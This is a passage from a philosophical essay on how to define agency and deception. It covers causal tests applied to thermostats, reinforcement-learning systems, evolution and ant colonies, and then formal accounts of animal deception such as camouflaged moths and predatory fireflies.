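| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

In general, choosing right has an advantage of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) over choosing left. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so the experimenters have evidence that it is an agent, but they don't yet know what it wants. It might want the cheese, or it might just care about where it ends up.

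To find out, they break the causal chain and check which of the mouse's responses remain. Suppose they set q to 0.5, making the mouse equally likely to find cheese wherever it goes. The mouse then has no reason to change its policy when the ice changes, so the ice mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Finding the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse's response to q can't be explained by treating cheese as a means to something else.

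The experimenters also need to check that the mouse responds to the cheese's location because its choice affects whether it gets the cheese. They can do this by setting p to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. If the mouse also passes this check, Kenton and colleagues call the link from the mechanism for U to the mouse's policy "terminal". A variable whose mechanism responds through a terminal link is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a utility, or goal. The experimenters can therefore identify D as the decision and U as the goal without having assumed either.

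The proof that this procedure works makes strong assumptions about the mouse. It requires agents that always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones for no reason. The changes also have to be large enough to affect which policy is best. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so the mouse has no reason to change its behavior. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

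### The heater that cools

By the same test, a thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it doesn't adapt when someone swaps its heater for a cooler. If it is set to 20° and the room falls to 17°, the thermostat turns on the cooler. The room then falls to 16°, so the thermostat keeps the cooler running. A person operating the switch would soon notice the room getting colder and turn the cooler off. The example also reveals a weakness in the cybernetic account, since whether a thermostat narrows or widens the gap between the room's temperature and its target depends on what it is connected to.

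A defender of the thermostat might point out that it does adapt to some changes, since it runs the heater for longer in a draughty house. One reply is that its rule stays the same, because a reading of 17° turns the heater on in any house. But if an observer leaves the readings out of the model and records only how many hours a night the thermostat calls for heat, the hours recorded will vary with draughts. The check that breaks the causal chain still gives the right verdict. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the thermostat still calls for heat longer in the draughty house, even though this no longer achieves anything. A householder who knew about the wire wouldn't bother. McCarthy had considered the same broken thermostat and wanted to say that it still knows the room is cold, since that would help someone repair it. It may know this, but it isn't using the knowledge to achieve anything.

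The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because if it had controlled a cooler instead of a heater, the designers would have built it to turn the cooler on above 20°. This is close to Searle's view that tools extend our purposes, although Searle would say that only the designers have purposes.

The larger system's status as an agent has little to do with thermostats in particular. If someone cuts a plug to fit a pipe, they would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plug and its maker together are also an agent by this definition. The plug alone is not, and neither is a rock that happens to fit. People hesitate over whether a thermostat is an agent but not over whether a plug is, presumably because a thermostat responds to the room. The definition treats the two alike, which is a real weakness if it is meant to match ordinary usage. This matters less to Kenton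 and colleagues, who want to find goal-directed influence and consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of such influence from whatever created them.

They give a parallel verdict on systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Suppose a program plays the mouse, learns to go right, and is then frozen. If someone moves the cheese, the program keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Retraining would teach it to go left and bring the rate back to 0.70. So the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. Training could produce an exception, such as a policy that tries both sides for a while and settles on the better one, which would adapt without retraining.

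A single program can also count as one agent or two, depending on how much detail the model of it includes. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If someone changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor's behavior doesn't change, because the actor responds only to the critic, while the critic responds to the world. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify them as two agents, one trying to follow advice and the other trying to give accurate advice. In a less detailed model, they find one agent that seeks reward. They warn against a tempting third model, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of its environment, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

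### Does the frame dissolve the case?

In 2025 Abel and colleagues used the thermostat as their main example to argue that agency always depends on a frame. They start from four conditions, largely due to Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They then argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior choice.

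The choice of where to draw the thermostat's boundary is the easiest to see. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Likewise, "the thermostat" might mean the switch on the wall, the switch and the heater, or both of those and the designers.

The second condition is meant to distinguish a bird flapping its wings from a wall falling over when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues argue that this requires a causal model, and somebody has to choose its variables. They rely on Kenton and colleagues, who give the example of a thermometer. A blueprint determines what kind of thermometer gets built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer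 becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings.

For the third condition, Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, whatever anyone wants. One could call that its goal, just as one could say a rock's goal is to be at the bottom of a hill. Any principle for ruling out such goals is another choice.

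Adaptation raises a similar problem. An ordinary thermostat does different things at 17° and 23° but follows the same rule at both, so whether it adapts depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change. The same ambiguity affects language models. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) credits them with "contextual" adaptation, because they adjust to the conversation so far while their parameters stay fixed. If only changes to the parameters count, they don't adapt during a conversation.

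Abel and colleagues call all these choices arbitrary. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

Whether a system is an agent can depend on the frame of reference and still be an objective fact. A car's speed is 100 km/h relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, and both are objective facts. Similarly, it is a fact that the thermostat by itself keeps its rule when someone swaps the heater, and that its designers would have changed the rule.

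McCarthy had made the general point in 1979. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He noticed that such a claim is definitely true or false only within a theory that specifies what to vary and what to hold fixed. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil fell because his knees were straight or because his weight was on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing, whether or not that theory is any good.

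We can still judge whether a thermostat is an agent if agency is frame-dependent, but the verdict is incomplete until its author states the frame. The choice of frame isn't always arbitrary, since one frame may suit a purpose better than another. A plumber who replaces a heater with a cooler, for example, needs a verdict on the thermostat alone, because its designers won't be there to rewire it. The choice of boundary is also less troubling than the other choices, because moving the boundary just changes which system we are talking about. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary might seem different in kind, so they rest their argument on all four conditions.

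Their argument is strongest on the goal condition. Calling "set the room to 20°" a meaningful goal doesn't make it one, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness might be developed into a principle for doing so. That would at least explain why the thermostat is borderline, since treating it as an agent is slightly useful to some people some of the time.

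### Recent verdicts

Most recent papers that consider the thermostat say it isn't an agent, though for different reasons. Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and require an agent to generate actions towards an objective, model how those actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Kagan and colleagues propose only a necessary condition for agency, that a system's own activity must change how it processes information.

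In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require more of an agent: it must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and be able to reliably pick the best. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus might put the chance of rain at 0.8, the value of exercise at +5 and the value of getting wet at −10. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, or −3 on average, so she should take the bus if that is worth more. A thermostat doesn't meet these requirements because it doesn't compare alternative actions in this way.

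| Paper | Is a thermostat an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues (2025) | Depends on the frame | Each condition of agency requires a prior choice |
| Miehling and colleagues (2025) | No | It has no model of outcomes and can't adapt if they change |
| Kagan and colleagues (2025) | No | Its activity never changes how it processes information |
| Adlam and colleagues (2025) | Not in their sense | It doesn't model the world or compare actions |
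| Ferreira (2026) | No, by implication | An agent must also weigh what matters in its situation |

The four negative verdicts all apply to the thermostat alone. Including the designers would reverse them, since people model the world, adapt and weigh alternatives. Miehling and colleagues don't contradict Kenton and colleagues' verdict that a thermostat and its creation process form an agent, because that verdict applies to a larger system.

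The choice of boundary also explains an oddity in how Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems, the only ones that can be agents, have rules that change. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in Class II. McCarthy's thermostat shows how both could be right. Between its two thresholds it leaves the heat as it is, so something has to retain whether the heat is on. If the thermostat's own switch does this, the thermostat has memory. If the furnace carries on until it receives another message, the memory is in the furnace. In both cases the thermostat falls outside Class III, so it cannot be an agent under their definition.

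Other disagreements are about the definition and would remain however one drew the boundary. Adlam and colleagues note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook classes thermostats as "simple reflex agents" because they act on what they currently perceive by fixed rules. Adlam and colleagues agree with Russell and Norvig about which device is meant and how it works, and differ only over how much an agent has to do. They want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, and they allow that other fields may need other concepts, so they don't think the textbook is mistaken.

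So many definitions exclude the ordinary thermostat that it does little to distinguish between them. A slightly more capable thermostat is more useful for this. McCarthy imagined a heating system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they failed. Suppose that once a week a thermostat runs the device it controls for ten minutes, leaves it off for ten minutes, and compares the results. It then turns the device on below 20° if the device warms the room, or above 20° if the device cools it.

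This thermostat copes with the swapped heater without help from its designers, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. It also seems to meet Kagan and colleagues' necessary condition, since the results of its own activity change its rule. But it doesn't meet Adlam and colleagues' requirement, because it learns what its device does by trying it and never uses a model to predict the consequences of alternative actions. Anyone who finds it absurd to call this thermostat an agent has an objection to defining agency by adaptation alone, wherever the boundary goes.

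More capable systems may need a model in order to adapt. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof doesn't apply to the improved thermostat, which can adapt to only one kind of change. If someone connected it to a radio, it would detect that the radio had no effect on the temperature, keep the same rule, and go on playing the radio whenever the room was cold.

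## Evolution as an agent and as a source of agency

Evolution is a good test case because it seems to give an ant its purpose, as engineers do for a thermostat, even though the ant has no designer. The ant's ancestors went through natural selection, the process in which variants that leave more offspring become more common. This raises two separate questions, which can have different answers: whether natural selection is itself an agent, and whether organisms owe their apparent agency to it. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), for instance, describes evolution as a physical process devoid of meaning that can still produce organisms with goals.

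In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two kinds of agential thinking. As Wilson explains in a review of the book, "type 1" thinking treats the products of selection as agents, as when biologists describe a cactus's spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it. "Type 2" thinking treats the process of selection as the agent, as when people speak of Mother Nature choosing the best traits. The psychologist Michael Tomasello does this in *The Evolution of Agency* when he writes that "Nature builds psychological agents". Okasha thinks type 1 thinking is often justified and type 2 thinking often confuses people. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 thinking is probably more harmful than useful, but notes that Hannah Rubin has defended it.

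### The case for calling it an agent

Natural selection produces organisms that fit their conditions, and it produces different organisms when the conditions change. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) compares a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations, and counts both as adaptation at different speeds.

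Suppose 1% of a population has thick fur, and in a cold climate thick-furred animals leave 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that the others leave. If offspring take after their parents, the ratio of thick-furred animals to the others grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and thick fur spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in 97 generations. If the climate then warms and the advantage reverses, another 97 generations will bring it back to 1%.

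This looks like counterfactual adaptation. If we treat the mix of coats as the population's policy, the policy changes when the effects of fur change. We can also break the causal chain, as with the mouse and the cheese. Suppose keepers house and feed the animals so that they all leave the same number of offspring, whatever their coats. The mix may still change by chance, but it no longer responds to the climate, so warmth mattered only as a means of leaving offspring. By this test the population is an agent whose goal is reproduction. It adapts very slowly, but that doesn't rule it out, because Kenton and colleagues measure a policy only once learning has settled.

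A population can correct a mistake that none of its members notices. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models an artificial agent that varies its behaviour in the direction of a wrong target. Suppose the behaviour is a single number, the agent's evaluator rewards 10, and the best behaviour is really 6. The agent's score will improve until it settles at 10. The population can still recover, because reproduction depends on how well agents actually do, not on the evaluator's score.

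### The case against

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues in one sentence that evolution can't have agency because it is non-teleological, meaning that it isn't directed at any end. More specific objections are stronger than this one, which assumes the point in dispute and so won't persuade anyone who accepts the test above.

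One argument against calling evolution an agent is that nothing in the process represents a goal. When a mouse learns where the cheese is, something in its brain registers that it got the cheese, but nothing in evolution registers how many offspring thick-furred animals leave. The offspring simply inherit the thick fur.

Selection also has no foresight. Suppose two changes to an animal's jaw would together raise its number of offspring from 10 to 12, but the first change alone would lower it to 9. An engineer would accept the worse jaw temporarily to get the better one. Under selection, animals with only the first change decline by a tenth relative to the rest each generation, falling to 12% of their original share after 20 generations. The second change has to arise by chance in one of the few that remain. Evolution is therefore not an agent under Adlam and colleagues' definition, which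 requires an agent to use a model to compare actions. But the improved thermostat that tests its heater once a week also lacks foresight, and it passes Kenton and colleagues' test.

It is also hard to say whose goal reproduction would be. Suppose every animal leaves 10 offspring, except that each altruist gives up one of its own and thereby adds three to its group, spread evenly over all the members. Take two groups of 100 animals:

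| Group | Altruists before | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish animal | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly altruists | 90% | 11.7 | 12.7 | 89.2% |
| Mostly selfish | 10% | 9.3 | 10.3 | 9.1% |
| Both together | 50% | 11.46 | 10.54 | 52.1% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more of them grows faster. Evolution would therefore seem to be pursuing selfishness to someone watching either group alone, but altruism to someone watching both. In Carroll's interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha recalls that Darwin saw this conflict. People willing to die for their tribe would often leave no offspring, but a tribe with many such people might defeat its rivals.

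If the groups stay separate, selfish animals eventually take over both. Each animal then leaves 10 offspring, whereas each animal in a group of altruists would have left 12. This fits Okasha's conclusion, which Wilson reports, that the general claim that selection maximises fitness has no theoretical justification.

Okasha thinks we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved for a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. Wilson objects that human beings are agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. But a person with conflicting desires has to do one thing or the other, whereas the two groups of animals never have to settle on a single course of action. Someone who relies on the causal test could fairly reply that the test identifies several agents here, as it did with the actor and the critic, but they would then be giving up the claim that evolution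 as a whole is an agent.

### Selection and control

Part of the dispute comes from the word "optimisation", which covers two activities that Demski (2019) separates in *Selection vs Control*. Selection means trying many candidates, getting feedback on each, and keeping the best, as a computer program might do with thousands of wing designs. Control means steering along a single path with no second attempt, as a heat-seeking missile does. *Control vs selection* illustrates selection with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, so you can visit places until you find your target.

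The distinction affects how we measure success. We can compare a selected design with the rejected ones, but the missile flies only once, so we have to compare its path with an imagined alternative. The result depends on which alternative we choose.

Demski considers evolution obviously a selection process, but it is an odd one. Demski gives it as a counterexample to a possible definition of selection as optimisation in which only the end result matters. When a computer searches for a wing design, only the final design matters, and the failures use up only computing time. In evolution the failures are dead animals, and the process ends if every animal dies. Evolution also differs in that an altruist's success depends on how many other altruists are around, whereas testing one wing doesn't change how good the others are.

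Classing evolution as selection rather than control doesn't settle whether it is an agent, since a sieve also selects. Demski was responding to a definition under which an optimiser must search through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Evolution searches but has no represented objective, so it seems not to meet the definition. A chess program, which does meet it, tries out moves on a model of the board and discards the bad ones before making a real move, so it uses selection for control. Evolution has no model in which to try out organisms, so it can only test real ones.

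Those trials have produced very good controllers. Demski compares plants to complex thermostats. Tomasello explains that selection would produce controllers because no organism can be born prepared for every situation it might meet, so some evolved to pursue goals and monitor their progress.

### Whose decision is it when an ant fights?

The idea that organisms owe their apparent agency to selection is much less controversial. Some writers claim that natural selection can't explain this agency, but *Biological agency* rejects the claim as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. A harder question is whether an ant's agency is its own.

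Evolution came up in an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper. A reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. A member of the team replied that a reflex would be different if people had evolved differently, so it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The team member said the same of the ant's decision.

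This goes further than the definition, which implies that the ant together with the process that created it is an agent, but not that the process decided anything. The comparison with designers is also loose. An engineer who hears that the heater is now a cooler will change the design before building anything, while selection among thermostats would act only after many households had gone cold. Another reader, Roman Leventov, objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find "a system with its creation process" a strange one. That seems a bigger problem for the ant than for the thermostat, since the ant's creation process includes millions of years of ancestors.

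It is also unclear which goal the ant inherited. Wilson describes fire ants whose workers decapitate some queens of their own species. These queens carry two identical copies of a gene called Gp-9, while the workers have a different combination and probably recognise such queens by smell. One can say that a version of the gene has the goal of eliminating its rival. But Wilson points out that one can also describe the killing as a trait of whole ants, without attributing goals to genes. Both descriptions fit the ants' evolutionary history.

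The same member of Kenton's team suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

### A colony that has to evolve again

An ant colony may qualify as an agent more clearly than a single ant does. Okasha contrasts a buffalo herd, which is just a lot of buffalo living together, with a honeybee colony, whose members divide up the work. A colony organised like that is at least a candidate for being a single agent.

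A hypothetical ant colony's foragers walk fifty metres east every morning because their ancestors found food there. If someone moves the food to the west, the foragers keep walking east and the colony starves. But if there are thousands of such colonies, and a mutation sends the foragers of a few of them west, the descendants of those few will eventually replace the rest. By the causal test, the population of colonies under selection is an agent and the single colony isn't. This seems right, because the single colony only fits the conditions that produced it, as a plug cut to fit a pipe does.

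Real colonies are more flexible. *A phylogeny of agents* (2025) describes harvester ants that find the food again if someone moves it and look for another route if someone blocks the path. Each ant follows the same simple rules throughout, so a critic could say that the colony is applying a fixed policy to new circumstances, like a thermostat in a draughty house. But when a trail stops leading to food, ants stop renewing its scent and the colony abandons it, whereas a thermostat with a cut wire keeps signalling for heat.

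The colony's flexibility has limits, which is why slow-acting ant bait works. Workers carry the poison home as food, lay trails to the bait, and fetch more.

| Change | Colony with a fixed route | Harvester colony | Many colonies under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food moves | Carries on | Adapts at once | Adapt over generations |
| Food becomes a slow poison | Carries on | Carries on | Adapt over generations, if some avoid it |

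The harvester colony's own goal is to bring home food, not to survive. Only the larger system that includes selection adapts in order to reproduce. How much agency belongs to the colony itself therefore depends on which change we consider. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A person who came across the bait, for example, could learn from others by reading the label.

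### What each verdict commits a definition to

A definition that counts evolution as an agent because populations adapt will probably count markets too. Firms that can't cover their costs close, so the mix of firms changes when customers' tastes change, even if no manager understands why. The definition will also count training procedures, as Kenton and colleagues already accept for reinforcement learning.

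Someone who excludes evolution may still have to include reinforcement learning or markets, depending on their reason. Reinforcement learning has a reward written down by an engineer and often a single learner, so it can't be excluded for lacking a represented goal or a single owner. It can often be excluded for lacking foresight, since training typically just strengthens whatever has worked so far. In a market, the traders plan ahead, but nobody holds the market's goal.

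Excluding evolution as an agent also creates a problem for the idea of inherited agency. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even if aliens were designed by other aliens, the chain of designers almost certainly began with natural selection. If a system can inherit agency only from an agent, and natural selection isn't one, then the ant has inherited none. It is simpler to say that the ant inherited behaviour that suits a goal, and to keep the word "agency" for whatever can adapt.

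Hamidi and Deacon say that a reinforcement-learning program has only borrowed standards, because an engineer decided what counts as success. Evolution can't explain where standards first came from, since it can't start until something survives and reproduces. They therefore describe a hypothetical virus-like unit in which one chemical process makes catalysts, another builds a container around them, and each keeps the other going. This unit can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone outside it setting the standard, so they grant it minimal agency. By the same reasoning, a program that learned to beat every human at Go from rewards its engineers chose would have no agency of its own. That may be acceptable to someone asking where purposes come from, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which systems will pursue a goal effectively.

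## Camouflaged animals and deception without intention

An animal can evolve a disguise without knowing that it has one. A moth that looks like bark doesn't intend to fool birds, so it doesn't deceive them under the traditional definition, which requires intent. By the same definition, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* don't deceive males of the genus *Photinus*, even though they answer the males' flashes as a *Photinus* female would and eat the males that approach. Yet biologists routinely call such animals deceptive.

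Simply dropping intention from the definition also fails, because the definition then counts some errors as deception. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call causes false beliefs without deceiving anyone. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, present this as a dilemma: a definition that requires intentions excludes most animals, while one that doesn't needs another way to separate deception from error.

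Keeping separate concepts of intentional and functional deception would avoid the dilemma, but Artiga and Paternotte prefer a single concept, partly because it would let biologists call a behavior deception without settling whether the animal intended it. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, discusses Kitui, a low-ranking vervet monkey who tended to give leopard alarms when a new male tried to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees and the newcomer stayed out. Kitui seems to have intended this, but it is hard to be sure.

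### What "camouflage" covers

In background matching, an animal resembles its background, as a peppered moth resembles bark, and predators fail to notice it. In masquerade, a predator may see the animal but mistake it for an object, as when it takes a stick insect for a twig. Mimics of other species also rely on misidentification. Some harmless snakes have the coloured rings of the venomous coral snake. Other patterns break up an animal's outline or make its speed hard to judge.

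Mimicry doesn't always look deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant, and their resemblance helps predators learn to avoid both. A bird that mistakes one for the other is still right to avoid it.

These categories describe what the predator gets wrong. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell instead distinguished four levels of deception by what produces it:

| Level | What produces the deception | Example |
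|---|---|---|
| 1 | The animal's appearance, which it can't help | A moth that looks like bark |
| 2 | A fixed response to something the animal detects | A *Photuris* female answering a male's flash |
| 3 | Learning that an act brings a reward | A dog that limps because limping has earned it attention |
| 4 | A plan to mislead | A human liar |

Only level 4 clearly meets the traditional definition. Kitui could belong at level 3 or 4, depending on whether he had only learned that leopard alarms kept rivals away or also understood that they worked by fooling other monkeys.

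### Does the bird believe anything false?

A bird that mistakes a stick insect for a twig has made an error, but it is less obvious that a bird has made one when it fails to notice a moth. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, distinguish between causing a false representation, maintaining an existing one, and preventing a true one from forming. They tentatively count only the first two as deception.

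On this view, whether the moth deceives the bird depends on what the bird represents. If the bird is searching a trunk and already takes it to be empty, the camouflage deceives it by maintaining a false representation. If the bird is flying past without representing anything about prey, the moth escapes notice without deceiving it. Artiga and Paternotte accept that the two cases differ and think the difference matters little. Their 2017 definition was broader because it also covered traits whose function is to stop a receiver from acquiring information.

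Most philosophers would distinguish deceiving someone from merely preventing them from learning the truth. This distinction works well for a person who keeps a secret. It is harder to apply to a bird that doesn't see a camouflaged moth on a tree trunk, because it requires deciding whether the bird represents the trunk as empty or just doesn't represent a moth.

### Skyrms's account and the moth

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids this question by defining deception in terms of probabilities. He wanted a theory that would cover signalling even between organisms with no plausible mental life, such as bacteria. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

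I(m, q) = log₂(P(q | m) / P(q)),

where P(q) is the probability of q before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. As Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, explains, these are objective probabilities and not the receiver's degrees of belief. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. It deceives if senders systematically benefit from this misinformation at the receiver's expense.

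Suppose a bird is searching tree trunks, and one patch of bark in ten has a moth on it. Bare patches always look bare. When there is a moth, the bird spots it 20% of the time, and otherwise the patch looks bare. Of every 1,000 patches, 900 are bare and look bare, while 80 look bare but have a moth. If we treat the bare look as a signal, then

P(moth | looks bare) = 80 / 980 ≈ 0.082.

When a moth is there, the bare look lowers the probability of the actual state from 0.1 to 0.082. It carries log₂(0.082 / 0.1), or about −0.29 bits, of information about the moth, so it is misinformation.

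Suppose that pecking at a patch uses 1 unit of the bird's energy and a moth provides 5. Pecking at a bare-looking patch would lose the bird about 0.59 units on average (0.082 × 5 − 1 ≈ −0.59), so it moves on. Skyrms compares each side's result with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. Here, the bird would have pecked and gained 4 units, and the moth would have died. The moth therefore benefits at the bird's expense, so the moth is deceptive on Skyrms's account.

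The verdict changes if the camouflage becomes perfect:

| How often the bird misses a moth | P(moth, given that the patch looks bare) | Information about the moth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | −3.19 bits |
| 50% | 0.053 | −0.93 bits |
| 80% | 0.082 | −0.29 bits |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0 bits |

If a bird always misses a perfectly camouflaged moth, a patch looks bare whether or not the moth is there, so its bare appearance carries no information. The moth doesn't misinform the bird and therefore doesn't deceive it. A badly camouflaged moth that happens to escape notice misinforms the bird the most.

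This makes some sense as a measure of how much a single look misleads the bird. If moths are nearly always visible, a bare-looking patch is strong evidence that there is no moth. But if the moth is a test case for deception, perfecting its camouflage shouldn't stop it from counting as deceptive. A defender of Skyrms could reply that the perfectly camouflaged moth only hides. That distinction would be reasonable if the account also applied it to less well camouflaged moths, since they are hiding too.

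### Fallis and Lewis on accuracy

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept Skyrms's general idea that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they argue that his formal version is too broad. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under the third. It isn't there, so your probabilities for the three cups change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, you now give a higher probability to a false possibility, that it is under the first. Under Skyrms's rule, you have therefore received misinformation, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup.

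Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. This definition gives the right result for the cups but an awkward one for the firefly, which Skyrms used as an obvious example of deception.

Suppose that when a male *Photinus* flashes, there is a 6% chance that a female of his own species is nearby, a 4% chance that a predatory *Photuris* female is, and a 90% chance that neither is. If females of both kinds always answer, an answering flash rules out the last possibility, raising the chance of a mate to 60% and the chance of a predator to 40%. When the answer comes from a predator, the male's probabilities are therefore more accurate than before, even though the predator is about to eat him. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the predator is being sneaky but not deceptive.

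They concede that the same flash was deceptive when the mimicry began. If predators answered only 1% of the time, an answering flash would lower the chance of a predator from 4% to 0.7%. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the flash stops being deceptive once it is "priced in". It still seems deceptive, since the predator does the same thing to catch each male, however common her trick has become.

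Birch also objects that formal epistemologists don't agree on how to measure accuracy. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores only the probability assigned to the true state, the predatory firefly's flash stops misleading males once predators answer more than about 6% of the time. Under the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all three possibilities, the flash misleads males until predators answer about 11% of the time. So if predators answer 8% of the time, whether they are deceiving males depends on which rule is used.

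A signal can keep misleading receivers even after they adapt to it. Fallis and Lewis describe a hypothetical species in which females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always signal "aquatic". When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the probability that she is amphibious, given her signal, falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The male's best response is to take her to the beach, where she scores 10. If he knew she was amphibious, he would take her to the water, where she scores 2. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy, so the deception can persist.

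They also object that Skyrms compares the sender's benefit with the wrong alternative. In another of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, but would get 0 from revealing the truth and 12 from a signal that gives the receiver no information. The misleading signal also earns less than the average of 4.5 for signals sent in that situation, so selection would make it rarer. Skyrms counts it as deceptive because it earns more than full disclosure would, although it may just be a mistake that selection hasn't yet removed.

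Fallis and Lewis later reconsidered the firefly problem in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. They acknowledge that mimicry is a prototypical example of animal deception and offer a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

### What the disguise is for

Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition of deception relies on function instead of the sender's benefit. A trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform a receiver or prevent it from acquiring some information, and the trait succeeds in doing so. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A moth looks like bark because its ancestors survived when birds overlooked them. The definition therefore counts even a perfectly camouflaged moth as deceptive, because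 its colouring has this history whether or not it changes any probabilities.

One of the two main objections to accounts like Skyrms's is that camouflage often isn't a signal. On a widely used definition, a signal works because the receiver has evolved to respond to it, but birds haven't evolved a response to stick insects as such. They treat a stick insect as they would treat a twig.

Deception also needn't benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived. When other prey is plentiful, a bird may lose nothing by overlooking a camouflaged insect. People sometimes tell white lies that help the listener at their own expense. Artiga and Paternotte couldn't find a real animal example of this, so they imagined an animal that detects an unfamiliar predator and warns its relatives with the alarm call for a different predator. The call is misleading and puts the caller at risk, but the relatives' response,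 though not ideal, is better than staying put. Selection could preserve such calls if they saved enough relatives.

Because functions depend on history, one of two identical animals can count as deceptive while the other doesn't. Suppose a mutation produces the first moth that looks like bark. Birds overlook it just as they will overlook its descendants, but selection hasn't yet favoured its colouring for that effect, so it isn't deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte accept a similar verdict about a sudden mutation that causes part of a population to misuse a signal, which they compare to a collective error. The verdict on the moth seems right if the aim is to separate deception from luck, since only the descendants owe their colouring to its success in hiding earlier moths from birds.

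### Birch on exploitation

Birch's objection to the functional account concerns ambiguous signals. Suppose a monkey has only one alarm call for both leopards and snakes. If each is present 1% of the time, and never both at once, the call raises the probability of each to 50%. When there is a leopard, the call also raises the probability of a snake, so it misinforms by Skyrms's rule. Part of the call's function is to produce this uncertainty in other monkeys, so that they look out for both dangers. The functional account would therefore count the call as deceptive if it adopted Skyrms's idea of misinformation, even though the caller is doing its best with the one call it has.

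Birch proposes that deception is the strategic exploitation of a receiver. A signal is deceptive in a situation X if it meets four conditions:

- It makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
- The receiver behaves that way because doing so has paid off in some other situation, X′, and the signal makes X′ more probable. Any benefit in X plays no part in the explanation.
- The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy.
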